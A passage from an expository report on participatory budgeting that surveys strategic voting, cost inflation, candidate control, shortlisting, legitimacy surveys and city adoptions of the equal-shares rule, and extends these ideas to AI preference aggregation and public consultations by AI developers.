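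The theorem is about rankings, and its conclusion can fail for approval ballots. Suppose all projects cost the same, and a voter only cares how many of the projects they like get funded. Under greedy by votes, leaving off a project they like can only hurt its chances, and adding one they don't like can only help its chances, so the voter does best by approving exactly the projects they like. *Designing Strategyproof Election Systems with Score Voting* (Cohen, Dardilhac and colleagues, 2022) shows that honest approval is not always best when costs differ, at least if the rule funds the set of projects with the most approvals in total.

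Greedy by votes has the same weakness. Suppose project A costs the whole budget, and B and C cost half each. A and B have 50 votes each, C has 49, and ties go to A. A voter who likes all three and votes for them gets only A. If they leave A off their ballot, B comes first, A no longer fits, and they get both B and C.

Goel and colleagues proved that knapsack ballots are strategy-proof, but they needed strong assumptions. The city must be able to fund any part of a project, and every ballot, like the final result, must spend exactly the whole budget. A voter's loss must also be the total difference between the result and their ideal budget. If voter $i$ would spend $w_i(p)$ on project $p$ and the city spends $w(p)$, the loss is $\sum_p|w_i(p)-w(p)|$. Minimising it is the same as maximising the overlap between the two budgets:

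$$\sum_p \min\big(w_i(p),w(p)\big)=b-\frac12\sum_p\big|w_i(p)-w(p)\big|.$$

The rule counts votes for each dollar separately. Suppose three voters have $10 to divide among three projects, and their ideal splits are (4, 5, 1), (3, 5, 2) and (0, 0, 10). The first three dollars for the first project get two votes each, and the fourth gets one. The rule funds the ten dollars with the most votes, which gives (3, 5, 2). If a voter's ballot puts a dollar where they don't want it, moving it to where they do never reduces the overlap between the result and their ideal split, so an honest ballot is always at least as good as any other.

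The result holds only approximately for projects that must be funded in full or not at all, such as a footbridge. It also covers only voters acting alone. In an example from Goel and colleagues, four voters have $2 to spend. Two want both dollars to go to project *a*, one wants a dollar each for *b* and *c*, and the fourth wants a dollar each for *d* and *e*. If everyone votes honestly, *a* gets both dollars. If the last two voters agree to both vote for a dollar each for *b* and *d*, and ties are broken in their favour, each gets one dollar of what they wanted instead of nothing.

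### Free-riding under equal shares

Proportional rules give voters another reason to vote dishonestly. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023) describes free-riding as misreporting a preference on an issue where the voter's favourite option would win without their support. A rule that tracks which voters have already got something they wanted then treats the free-rider as worse off than they are.

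Suppose ten voters have a budget of 1,000, so that equal shares gives each of them 100.

| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 500 | all ten |
| Garden | 300 | six |
| Skate park | 230 | the other four |

If everyone votes honestly and the rule uses cost utility, each voter pays 50 for the library. The garden's supporters have 300 left and buy the garden. The skate park's supporters have 200, 30 less than it costs, and completion can't fund it because only 200 of the budget remains.

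Now one skate park supporter dishonestly leaves the library off their ballot. The other nine voters pay 55.56 each, so the library still passes. The free-rider has 100 left and the other three skate park supporters have 44.44 each, for a total of 233.33, which is enough for the skate park. The garden's supporters have only 266.67 between them, and the 270 left in the budget is also too little for the garden. The skate park, which four people wanted, is therefore funded instead of the garden, which six wanted.

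The trick works less well when others copy it. If a garden supporter also hides their support for the library, neither group can afford its project at first. Add1 then raises everyone's share. The garden becomes affordable at 103, before the skate park does at 105, so the original result returns. If six of the ten hide their support, the remaining four have only 400 and can't buy the library with their starting shares.

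Free-riding can also backfire on the voter who tries it. In the Wieliczka sample, project 4 costs 1,400 and its six supporters have 1,500 between them. If voter 1 stopped supporting it to save money for project 1, the other five would have only 1,250. Before the completion step, equal shares would then fund projects 5 and 1, and voter 1 would get a project worth 600 instead of one worth 1,400. To free-ride safely, a voter has to know that the popular project can be funded without their support.

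Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, proved that a better proportional rule could not remove the temptation. He studied elections of a committee of $k$ people by approval ballot, which work like a budget vote where every project costs the same and the city can afford $k$ of them. His proportionality condition is very weak. If at least $n/k$ of the $n$ voters approve only a particular candidate, and no other voter approves that candidate, the candidate must win. His honesty condition is also weak. Leaving names off a ballot must never get a voter an extra winner they like on top of those they would have had anyway. No rule meets both conditions without sometimes electing people whom nobody approved. Peters had a computer search for a rule in small elections, found that none existed, and extended the proof to larger ones by hand.

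A city that wants proportional results therefore has to accept some opportunity for free-riding, and how much depends on the rule. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) tested rules that can split money among options in any proportions, in simulated elections with ten options and up to 100 voters. Under a rule that focuses on the worst-off voters, at least one voter could gain noticeably by free-riding in almost every election. Voters had little to gain under the Nash rule, which maximises the product of all voters' benefits. However, simulated voters are a poor guide to how residents behave, and neither rule is the method of equal shares.

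Real ballots suggest that coordinated free-riding could be powerful. In *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) recounted 551 elections using equal shares, completed with Phragmén's rule. Of the 3,639 losing projects, 1,605 (44%) would have had at least an even chance of winning if some or all of their supporters had approved nothing else. This shows what campaigns could do if supporters cooperated, but many would presumably refuse, because approving only one project means giving up any say over the rest of the budget.

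### Proposers who choose their price

Residents who propose projects can also act strategically. A cycling group could ask for new paint on a few lanes or for a whole network. Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Cost Selection in Participatory Budgeting*, treat this choice as a game. Each project has its own proposer, who names a cost $c(p)$. The project can't reasonably be built for less than its delivery cost $d(p)$. The proposer's payoff is

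$$c(p)-d(p)\ \text{ if the project wins},\qquad 0\ \text{ if it loses}.$$

The difference represents a larger or better project, not money the proposer keeps. The model assumes that everyone knows how people will vote and that voters ignore costs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of costs at which no proposer could do better by changing only their own project's cost.

The table applies the results to the Wieliczka sample, assuming that delivery costs are zero and ties go to the project with the lower number. A dash means the project gets nothing.

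| Project | Votes | Actual cost | Greedy by votes | Greedy by votes per cost | Equal shares (cost utility) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 600 | – | 455 | 500 |
| 2 | 4 | 800 | – | 455 | – |
| 4 | 6 | 1,400 | 2,500 | 682 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 5 | 1,000 | – | 568 | 500 |
| 7 | 3 | 1,200 | – | 341 | – |

Greedy by votes rewards inflated costs the most. The most popular project wins whatever it costs, so its proposer asks for the entire budget. Proposers of small, less popular projects have a reason to bundle them into one that more people will support. The study mentions that some cities get proposals to improve infrastructure "in areas X, Y, and Z", which look like such bundles.

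The greedy rule that funds projects in order of votes per unit of cost encourages proposers to request less money, because asking for too much lowers a project's rank. In the only equilibrium, each project gets a share of the budget proportional to its votes.

Under equal shares with cost utility, the proposer of the most popular project can ask for all the money its supporters have, which in the sample is six shares of 250. The proposer of the next project can then ask for whatever its supporters among the remaining voters have, and so on. Proposers of the most popular projects can thus gain by inflating their costs, but only up to a limit, because no project can cost more than its supporters' combined shares. Completion can loosen this limit. An equilibrium always exists under this rule, but may not exist with score utility or under Phragmén's rule, so proposers there might keep changing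 their costs from year to year.

Faliszewski and colleagues examined the 2022 vote in Wesoła, a district of Warsaw, and the 2019 vote in Kleine Wereld, part of Amsterdam's Noord district. For each project, they calculated the highest cost at which it would have won if nothing else had changed. Apart from projects with few votes, most could have won at a much higher cost. Under greedy by votes, the top projects could have cost vastly more and still won, while cutting the cost of an unpopular project rarely helped unless it then fit into the leftover money.

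The researchers then simulated 10,000 steps. At each step, one random proposer raised the cost of a winning project or cut the cost of a losing one by up to 10%. Under greedy by votes, one project ended up taking the whole budget. Under greedy by votes per cost, Phragmén's rule and equal shares with score utility, costs moved towards the level of support. Equal shares with cost utility funded fewer and more expensive projects than those three rules. Faliszewski and colleagues consider this an advantage because carrying out dozens of tiny projects takes a lot of city staff time.

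That finding complicates the usual view that equal shares favours cheap projects. The recounts used the costs that proposers had chosen under a greedy rule. If proposers learned how equal shares works, popular projects might become more expensive again. Proposals in Aarau were unusually cheap, but it was the town's first such vote, so nobody had earlier results to learn from.

The model probably overstates how far costs would rise, because proposers don't know the votes in advance, some voters care about cost, and city officials check the estimates. We also can't tell from a project's actual cost whether its proposer inflated it, because an expensive playground may just be a good one. The study is more convincing about whether each rule encourages proposers to raise or lower costs than about how many of them respond.

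### How the list of projects changes the result

Whoever controls the list of projects can change the result without touching a ballot. Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control*, give a small example with a budget of 2:

| Project | Cost | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | 1 | 3 |
| $c_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| $p$ | 1 | 1 |

Greedy by votes funds $c_1$, skips $c_2$ because it no longer fits the budget, and funds $p$. If officials remove $c_1$, the rule funds $c_2$ and has nothing left for $p$. So a project can lose because a more popular competitor was removed, and adding that competitor back would get it funded.

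The paper measures a losing project's strength by how few other projects a city would have to remove for it to win. The researchers tested this on 543 approval votes by removing every possible set of up to three projects. The table shows how many losing projects could have won after these removals.

| Rule | Losing projects | Could win after up to three removals |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy by votes | 10,531 | 47% |
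| Greedy by votes per cost | 5,771 | 37% |
| Phragmén | 6,004 | 43% |
| Equal shares | 7,412 | 40% |

In most of these cases, removing one project was enough, so an official who could predict the votes would often need to reject only one rival to make a chosen project win. Finding that rival can be very hard in theory, especially under Phragmén's rule and equal shares, but this gives little protection in practice. Checking all the equal-shares cases took about 5,000 hours of computing time, and most votes are small enough to check much faster.

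Almost any losing project looks unlucky if the right project is removed, so the paper also removes projects at random and calculates how often the losing project then wins. Random removal is closer to what happens when a few proposers miss the deadline. It also identifies a project's main rivals. In the 2019 vote in Ursynów, a district of Warsaw, one project had almost no chance of winning under greedy by votes unless a particular rival was removed.

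The earlier measures from Boehmer and colleagues concern steps a proposer could have taken: cutting the project's cost, finding more voters, or persuading supporters to drop other projects. The researchers applied these measures to the Green Million, a real vote in Wieliczka that used equal shares, in which 6,586 people chose among 64 projects. Three of the losing projects had quite different problems.

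| Project | Cost (złoty) | Votes | Extra votes needed | Cost cut needed | Could supporters rescue it by approving nothing else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 100,000 | 496 | about 3% | 20% | yes, fewer than 10% of them |
| 67 | 16,500 | 140 | about 15% | 70% | yes |
| 18 | 51,000 | 163 | about 25% | about 20% | no |

Project 67 lost because its supporters had already spent most of their money on more popular projects. Project 18 lost because its supporters had too little money from the start. Project 21 would have won with a slightly better campaign.

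Boehmer and colleagues suggest that cities publish such figures so that proposers understand why they lost. That would make equal shares easier to follow, but the proposers of projects 21 and 67 would also learn that they could win by asking supporters to vote for nothing else. This tactic isn't fully reliable, because under equal shares a project can win with a certain number of extra voters and lose with one more. Each new voter reduces everybody's starting share and can change the order of purchases.

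The removal measure gives rather different results from these older ones. Across all four rules, a project's chance of winning after up to three random removals correlated at only 0.33 to 0.56 with how small a cost cut or how few extra votes it needed to win. A project can be close to winning on one measure and far from it on another, so a city that publishes a single figure may mislead people.

### Shortlisting

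More proposals are usually eliminated before the vote than by it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, received over 1,300 proposals in one round and spent months reducing them to 20. The people who choose the shortlist have much more influence over the result than any voter. Pabulib's records can't show how they used that influence because the records leave out proposals rejected before the vote.

*Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* tests whether software could help. The researchers trained models on one year's vote in Toulouse, Wrocław or Warsaw and used them to predict how many votes each project would get in the next. Asking a language model to pick the most popular projects did little better than chance. Predictions improved when the model was given similar projects from the previous vote and their results. For each city and year, the best method's ranking of projects had a correlation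 of 0.39 to 0.56 with the actual ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The predictions are not accurate enough to decide what people may vote on. In Toulouse's 2024 vote, even the best list would have had to keep 140 of the 183 projects to include every winner. In Wrocław's 2017 vote, which had only five winners, one method put them all near the top. The test also covered only projects that had passed the cities' own screening, so it couldn't show how the models would treat the rest. The language models, GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 3, are not the strongest available, and stronger ones might predict better.

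Even with better predictions, a shortlist based on past votes would favour whatever won before, including things the city has already built. Proposers could also copy the wording of earlier winners to rank higher, and the researchers didn't test how well their method would cope with that. A published algorithm is easier to check than a committee with vague aims, but it is also easier to game. The researchers recommend their method only as a first ranking for people to review, alongside other aims such as diversity.

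### Campaigning and fraud

A voter who hides their support for a library is using their own ballot strategically, which the rules allow. An organised campaign asks many people to vote, or to vote in a particular way. Fraud breaks the rules, for example by casting ballots for people who didn't agree to it or by changing the count. A city can choose a voting rule that is harder to manipulate, limit or publicise campaigning, and check voters' identities, but none of these measures solves all three problems.

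In Boston's first citywide budget vote, a coalition of grassroots organisations brought in more than a quarter of the votes, by its own count. Nothing about this campaigning was improper, but a group that brought in as many votes for a single project could easily have decided what won.

Fraud is harder to document from records. A hundred identical ballots for a school playground might come from a hundred parents, from a campaign, or from one person with a list of names. Similarly, some Pabulib files list voters with an age of zero. A parent who votes for a baby commits fraud only if the city doesn't let children vote through their parents, but the ballot looks the same either way. An investigator would need identity checks, login data or witnesses to tell the difference, and cities rightly keep these out of anonymised files. The studies of strategy discussed here don't look for fraud, so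 they offer no evidence about how common it is.

### Raters who try to steer an AI model

People who compare answers for an AI developer can misreport their preferences too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists resistance to strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems in using machine learning to combine preferences.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses the problem mathematically. Each of $k$ raters compares $n$ pairs of answers. A rater's true preferences give a weight to each of $d$ features of an answer, such as its length or formality, but the rater can answer as if the weights were different. Raters care about how the final model behaves, so they choose the false weights that would move it closest to what they want.

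Two recent methods for learning from people who disagree are provably not strategy-proof. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can make the model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case by claiming to care strongly about a feature that nobody, including the rater, cares about. The method then accommodates this false preference at the expense of things the other raters do care about.

With $k$ raters, any strategy-proof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit, or 10% with ten raters. The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Roughly, a strategy-proof method has to either follow one rater whatever the others want or choose between two options fixed in advance, and either can be terrible for most people.

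Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that gives raters almost nothing to gain by lying. It estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median for each feature. To allow for errors in the estimates, it then picks the model that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. Suppose five people want answers of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 sentences, so the average and the median are both 5. If the last person says 17 instead, the average rises to the 7 they wanted, but the median stays at 5.

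The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many comparisons would halve it. This holds only if the comparisons cover the whole range of the model's behaviour and the model can combine any level of one feature with any level of another. The second condition is doubtful for features like length and detail.

Another drawback of medians is that they ignore sincere strong feelings as well as exaggerated ones. In the earlier example of the image-description service, the strong objections of 10 blind people outweighed the mild support of 90 sighted people for a restriction because the rule added up the ratings. Under a median rule, the restriction would pass because the median rating is 1.

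Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what would happen if raters were strategic, but don't measure how many are. Whether raters would act strategically depends on what they could gain and how likely they are to succeed.

Manipulating the preferences collected for an AI model could bring a much larger gain than manipulating a city budget vote, which might get a resident a skate park. Changing how a widely used model talks about a political party, a religion or a company's products could influence conversations in many countries. Most individual raters don't seek that kind of influence, but a government, a company or a campaign group might.

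A few participants could change whether a statement passes, even in a large consultation, because few people judge each one. OpenAI and Anthropic each consulted about 1,000 people, and a recruited participant can't bring friends along, as a resident can in an open vote, so one participant's chance of success looks small. But even if all 38,252 votes in the Anthropic exercise had gone to the 275 statements that survived moderation, each statement would have had only about 139 on average. Suppose the smaller opinion group cast 46 of those votes, with 39 in favour, and 90% of the larger group agreed. The statement would score about 0.76 and pass the cut-off of 0.723. If three of the 39 switched to "disagree", it would score 0.70 and fail. Participants didn't know the cut-off, so they would have had to guess which statements were close to it.

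OpenAI's CoVal gave individuals a different way to gain influence, because a criterion that one enthusiast added could carry more than 60% of the weight of one that 16 people strongly supported. Someone who wrote the same wish in three different ways could outweigh all 16, unless the data cleaning caught the repetition. CoVal was only a research tool, so participants had little reason to try this. They would have more reason if a developer announced in advance that the scores would determine how its model behaves.

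Paid raters who judge answers every day are a greater risk than survey participants, because each supplies many more comparisons and can learn how the developer uses those comparisons. A developer can reduce the risk by limiting how much any one person contributes and by giving the same pairs to several people. It can also test a rule before using it, by searching for the lie that would benefit each rater most. An and Du warn that in a related field, the design of auctions by machine learning, a weak search can miss profitable lies and make an auction look safer than it is.

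## Why people accept or reject a result

People may reject a result even when nobody manipulated the vote, and nearly everybody may like the result of a badly run one. A result has perceived legitimacy if people accept it, including those who wanted something else, and normative legitimacy if they have good reason to accept it. A survey can measure perceived legitimacy, but normative legitimacy depends on how the organisers ran the vote and what they did with the result.

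### Four conditions for a legitimate result

In their study of Aarau, Pournaras and colleagues use a common division of legitimacy into input (who takes part), throughput (how the process works) and output (what it produces). This leaves out whether anybody acts on the result. With that added, people have good reason to accept a decision if it meets four conditions:

- Fair access: the people it affects had a real chance to take part.
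- Fair procedure: the organisers set the rules in advance and applied them equally to everyone.
- Acceptable outcome: no group has a strong complaint about what it got.
- Actual authority: whoever controls the money carries out the result.

Suppose a city holds a two-day online vote and tells only homeowners' associations about it. The voters choose a swimming pool, and a later survey finds that 80% of residents are happy with the choice. Perceived legitimacy is high and the outcome is probably acceptable, but renters had no fair chance to take part. They happened to want a pool too, but if the city runs next year's vote the same way, it could easily fund something most renters don't want.

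Another city invites everyone to vote, explains its rule in advance and counts the ballots honestly. Cycle lanes win, but the council builds a car park. Access and procedure were fair and the voters' choice was reasonable, but residents have no reason to treat the car park as their decision. A survey taken on the day of the count would not have detected this problem, because it arose later.

### The Aarau surveys

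Aarau provides the best evidence on whether people accept equal shares in a real vote. The town sent flyers to all households, and 3,592 people answered a first survey between January and March 2023. After the June vote, 808 of those who had left an email address answered a second. The researchers used an anonymous code to link the surveys to the ballots, which gave them 252 voters who had answered both surveys.

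In each survey, people compared equal shares with the greedy rule.

| | Before the vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equal shares | 54% | 80% |
| Found equal shares fairer | 45% | 89% |

These are big changes, but the two surveys asked about different things. Before the vote, people judged the results of a simple made-up example, and afterwards they judged the real result. The example could have made equal shares look worse than it did in Aarau, which may explain some of the shift. Pournaras and colleagues mention a control condition, but the figures in the table compare the same people at two times, not people who experienced equal shares with people who didn't. People who disliked the process may also have been less likely to answer the second survey.

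The researchers particularly wanted to know whether losers accepted the result. Supporters of "Wild bees' paradise", the popular project that equal shares didn't fund, still preferred equal shares on the whole and found it fairer. Support for equal shares was higher among voters who did badly from the result than among those who did well. Losers' support is much better evidence that people see a rule as legitimate than winners' approval is. However, in some of the groups the researchers examined, more people moved towards the greedy rule than away from it.

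Explaining the method made little difference. After people had seen the two results, reading how each rule worked added about five percentage points to the shift towards equal shares on both questions. Only 53% said they understood how equal shares calculates the winners, while 56% understood why it seldom funds expensive popular projects and 41% thought that was fair. The 41% is hard to reconcile with the 89% who found equal shares fairer, unless many people disliked this feature of the rule but disliked the greedy result more.

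To find out who changed their minds, the researchers trained models on people's survey answers and ballots to predict which rule each person preferred before and after the vote. The best model was right about 86% of the time. People who switched to equal shares tended to be altruistic, willing to compromise, in favour of ballots that let them say more, and opposed to the bee project. People who switched to the greedy rule tended to be mistrustful, dissatisfied and poorly represented by the result, and to support the bee project.

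The paper describes these traits as causes, but the models show only which traits help predict a change. Dissatisfaction could just as easily result from losing. The second group must also have been small. At most about 50 of the 252 voters could have switched to the greedy rule, because only 20% preferred it at the end and some of them had preferred it all along.

The researchers who evaluated Aarau's vote had also helped design it. They had access to data that outsiders would have struggled to get, but also an interest in the outcome, which affects how they describe the findings. They associate the move to the greedy rule with "democratic backsliding", although a voter may dislike the rule simply because it rejected a project they wanted, such as a bee garden.

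The town's final report is more restrained. Odermatt, Good and Najdl (2025), in *Stadtidee*, put average support for using equal shares again at 6.49 on a scale from 1 to 10, which is a majority in favour but not an enthusiastic one. The town was also a partner in the project, so neither account is fully independent.

### A fictional vote in Zurich

Aarau chose its ballot and rule partly because of an experiment in Zurich a few months earlier. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) asked 180 students to divide 60,000 francs among 24 projects, most of them adapted from a real Zurich vote. Each project cost 5,000 or 10,000 francs. To encourage the students to take the task seriously, the researchers paid them up to 20 francs extra, depending on how much money their chosen projects won.

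Every student filled in six ballots, always in the same order: approve any number of projects, approve five, distribute five points, distribute ten points, rank five projects, and distribute ten points among those five. They then ranked the formats by how strongly they would recommend them to a city. They recommended ranking five projects and distributing ten points among five most strongly, and approving any number least strongly, although they found it the easiest. Students' recommendations were strongly predicted by how well a format captured their preferences, and ease made almost no difference. In their comments, 105 students complained that approving any number didn't let them set priorities or was otherwise unclear.

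Fairstein and colleagues found that approving a limited number of projects gave the best user experience. But each of their participants used only one format, so those who approved projects couldn't compare that with ranking them or dividing points. The ballots in the two studies also differed. Fairstein and colleagues had people rank every project or divide 100 points, which is much more work than ranking five projects.

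The preferred formats barely changed the result. Switching between two formats changed the outcome for an average of 1.7 of the 24 projects under the greedy rule and 1.1 under equal shares. Most of the difference came from unlimited approval. A city could therefore use a simple tick-box ballot with little effect on what it funds, but some voters might feel they couldn't say what they wanted.

For the second part, the researchers simulated 200 voters and showed the students what each rule would fund. They called the greedy rule "Method A" and equal shares "Method B". On a fairness scale from 1 to 5, students rated the greedy result 2.99 and the equal-shares result 3.61. They also rated the greedy result as fairer when it included more of their own favourites. Their ratings of the equal-shares result were not significantly linked to how many of their favourites it included, which suggests that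 people can judge a result fair without gaining from it.

Each student then saw one of three explanations. The table shows how the fairness ratings changed, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the explanation showed | Equal shares | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|
| How each rule works | 0.54 to 1.03 | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| How much money went to projects each voter supported | 0.63 to 0.80 | slightly negative to slightly positive |
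| Spending by district and topic | 0.64 to 0.97 | about neutral to −0.31 |

The description of how the rules work helped equal shares most, even though only 49% of the students who read it said they understood equal shares well, compared with 87% for the greedy rule. Students also said they trusted equal shares more afterwards, but the researchers changed the wording of the trust scale between the two rounds, so the size of the increase means little.

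The district charts were not a neutral test, because they put each rule's spending next to the make-up of the population, which invites people to judge a result by its proportionality. A chart of how many votes each losing project had received might have helped the greedy rule instead. Dominik Peters, one of the inventors of equal shares, also co-wrote the study. The participants were students, 164 of whom had never heard of participatory budgeting, and the vote they judged would not lead to any project being built. The experiment shows that equal shares can appeal to people who have no stake in the result, but Aarau is a better guide to how people with a stake react.

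### What to tell people who lost

After a greedy count, a city can tell supporters of a losing project that other projects got more votes and used up the money. Equal shares needs a longer explanation, because a project can lose to one with fewer votes. In the Wieliczka sample, equal shares with cost utility and Add1 funds project 1, which has four votes, and rejects project 5, which has five. The city can use the payments to explain this result to voters 4 and 7, who supported project 5 and got nothing.

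| Supporters of project 5 | Starting shares | Spent on project 4 | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 3, 9 and 10 | 801 | 700 | 101 |
| Voters 4 and 7 | 534 | 0 | 534 |
| All five | 1,335 | 700 | 635 |

Project 5 cost 1,000, so its supporters were 365 short. The city can tell voters 4 and 7 that most of the project's other supporters had already spent their money on something else they wanted. In a real vote, the city would publish only the totals, since individual payments would reveal how people voted.

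Voters 4 and 7 might not be satisfied, because they never spent their shares and the town left 500 of its budget unused. The payments show that the town applied its rule correctly, but they don't show whether it should have chosen that rule or that way of completing it.

Most cities use the greedy rule, which produces no payments. Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters (2026), in *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, work backwards from the winners instead, whoever or whatever chose them. In the basic version every option costs 1. The method invents a budget for each voter, which the voter can spend only on winners they approved. Let $p(i,c)$ be what voter $i$ pays towards option $c$, and $r_i$ what the voter has left. The payments must satisfy

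$$\sum_i p(i,c)=1\ \text{ for each winner } c,\qquad \sum_{i\text{ approves }c} r_i\le 1\ \text{ for each loser } c.$$

Under the second condition, the supporters of a losing option never have more left in their combined budgets than the option costs. The budgets then show how much influence each voter had.

Suppose six people approve A and B, four others approve only C, and there is room for two winners. If A and B win, the six must pay 2 in total, or a third each on average. The four can have at most 1 left between them, or a quarter each. No set of payments can make the budgets equal, so the six have more influence per person. If A and C win, everyone can have a budget of a quarter. Each of the six pays a sixth for A and keeps a twelfth, and each of the four spends everything on C.

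Payments like these exist for any set of winners, as long as each option has at least one supporter, so a city defending a result has to show that the voters' budgets are close to equal. Several sets of payments may fit the same result, and Boehmer and colleagues prove that no method of choosing among them can have all the properties they want. In their tests on artificial and real votes, results that did badly on the proportionality test EJR+ tended to leave some voters with very low budgets. This suggests that the method could help a city check whether a district with no winning project got less than its share or got its share through projects elsewhere. The tests didn't measure whether such an explanation would change voters' minds.

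Pabulib added a simpler tool in 2026, a page that compares the official winners of an approval vote with the winners under equal shares. It could reassure people whose project loses under both rules. But it would give people whose project loses only under the official rule a good reason to complain, so a city might hesitate to show it.

### Which cities have adopted equal shares

Wieliczka was the first to use equal shares, in April 2023, but only for its Green Million vote. According to *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, a page on the website of the rule's developers, equal shares greatly reduced the proportion of voters with no influence on the result and kept projects from the south of the municipality from missing out on funding.

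Half the voters had chosen only one project, so if that project lost, equal shares often had nothing to spend their money on. When Świecie, a Polish municipality of 32,800 people, adopted equal shares later that year, it required everyone to choose at least three projects, as *Świecie 2023* explains. The municipality funded 17 of 22 projects, whereas the greedy rule would have funded nine. The second most popular project lost because it would have taken 37% of the budget with the support of only 24% of voters.

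Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland have also used the rule. In 2025 the council of Pruszków, near Warsaw, adopted it for the town's entire budget vote, worth about 2.2 million złoty. The surrounding county had tried it first, and the council liked the results, according to the University of Warsaw, where Piotr Skowron, another of the rule's inventors, works. Voters can free-ride under the rule, so the university overstates its case when it calls the rule resistant to manipulation and says there are practically no arguments against it.

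Nobody seems to have published an account of a city dropping equal shares. This is mildly encouraging, but most adoptions are recent, and much of the information about them comes from people who promote the rule. Their lists might not include a town that quietly went back to counting votes.

### Whether the winners get built

Aarau has published unusually detailed figures on whether winning projects were carried out. By the end of 2024, the people behind the 17 projects had completed nine, received extensions for five and given up on three.

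| Status | Projects | Money requested (francs) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | 9 | 30,000 | film nights at the swimming pool, a shared wardrobe, boules |
| Extended | 5 | 10,800 | a herb garden, a long communal table |
| Abandoned | 3 | 8,600 | public bicycle pumps, a community field, a hedge |

Odermatt and colleagues give a reason for every delay and failure. There was no suitable land for the field, and the pumps and the hedge proved impractical within their budgets. The town now plans to provide the pumps itself. One organiser was ill, and bad weather spoiled the communal table, so its organisers planned to repeat it. Equal shares doesn't seem to have caused the failures, because two of the three abandoned projects would also have won under the greedy rule. But Aarau expected proposers to carry out their own ideas, so with 17 winners instead of seven, more volunteers have to find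 the time and more people need advice from the town.

The process was expensive for its size. By January 2025 Aarau had spent about 29,000 francs on the projects and 59,000 on outside help, publicity and events, not counting staff time. Some of the cost came from running the process for the first time, and the research added a lot of work for staff.

Aarau's vote did fairly well on procedure and authority but less well on access, even though the people who answered the surveys mostly accepted the result. The town hoped for 5,000 voters and got about 1,700. It let some people vote who can't in ordinary elections, but everyone had to log in with a social security number, which the town itself considers inconvenient. About a fifth of the voters lived outside Aarau, and the town worries about what would happen if outsiders outnumbered residents. Among 296 survey respondents who hadn't voted,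 the most common reasons were lack of time (17%) and forgetting (13%). Few cited distrust of the process.

### Who has the final say over an AI system

The exercises run by AI developers differ from city votes most in their authority. Anthropic and OpenAI both did badly on access, because almost no one affected by their models had a chance to take part. Anthropic's exercise did better than OpenAI's on procedure because it had a voting rule.

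Neither exercise included anything like Aarau's second survey, so neither measured whether participants accepted the result. A developer could fill this gap with little effort by showing participants which statements won under two different rules, then asking the people whose statements lost whether they accept the result and which rule they find fairer.

Such a survey would give the public no authority, because both companies kept the final decision. Unlike the council that built a car park, neither company had promised to follow the result. A consultation can be honest and useful as long as nobody later presents it as a public decision.

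OpenAI's main reason for keeping the final say is that participants can't see a rule's effects on a mass scale. Cities also worry about unworkable projects, but they screen out most of them before the vote, and in Poland the council must then fund the winners. A developer could do the same on a limited range of questions, such as how a model handles political topics by default. It would screen the options first, publish its reasons for rejecting any, and commit in advance to adopt whatever won. Its most important safety rules could stay outside the vote, as most of a city's budget does.

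A stronger argument against binding votes is that nobody authorised these 1,000 people to decide for everyone else. A law or an elected council backs a city's budget vote, and all eligible residents can take part. If a panel leaves some groups out, a binding result still applies to them, whereas a company that only takes advice can correct for the omission. People would also have more reason to manipulate a binding vote. A developer should therefore improve access before it gives a vote much authority, or it might make the decision less legitimate.

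A company that keeps the final say can publish a reason for each proposal it declines, as Aarau did for its abandoned projects. OpenAI took a step towards this when it separated the proposals it had adopted from those it had postponed or rejected. With a full list of such decisions over several years, outsiders could check whether the public's view ever prevails when the company disagrees with it.

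## Budgeting rules applied to AI statements and feedback

A developer that asks the public about its AI system may get hundreds of comments, which somebody has to condense into a text short enough to read. Space in that text is limited, much like money in a city budget, because every sentence leaves fewer words for the others. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) treat the task as a budget problem in *Generative Social Choice*, which extends an earlier paper of the same name by Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023). Both papers use a language model to write a slate, a set of statements chosen together to represent the participants.

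### A word limit as a budget

The statements take the place of projects. The cost $c(\alpha)$ of a statement $\alpha$ is its length in words, and the budget $B$ is the word limit for the whole slate. If there are $n$ participants, each controls $B/n$ words, so a statement needs at least this many supporters:

$$\left\lceil \frac{c(\alpha)\,n}{B} \right\rceil.$$

With 80 participants and a limit of 160 words, everyone controls two words, and a 20-word statement needs ten supporters.

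A city gives voters a list of projects, but any sentence could be an option when people are choosing statements, and nobody could rate them all. The method therefore uses a language model to answer two kinds of query. In a discriminative query, the model reads what one participant wrote and estimates how strongly that person would agree with a particular statement. In a generative query, the model is given a group of participants, a level of agreement and a maximum length, and tries to write the statement that most people in the group would support at that level or higher.

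The algorithm works like this:

1. Start with every participant unrepresented, and with the highest level of agreement.
2. Use the generative query to write a statement for the unrepresented participants, trying the shortest length first.
3. Use the discriminative query to count how many of them would agree with it at the current level.
4. If there are enough supporters to pay for the statement, add it to the slate. Remove as many supporters as it takes to pay, starting with those who agree most, and go back to step 2.
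5. If there are too few, allow a longer statement. Once no affordable length works, lower the level of agreement by one and start again with the shortest length.

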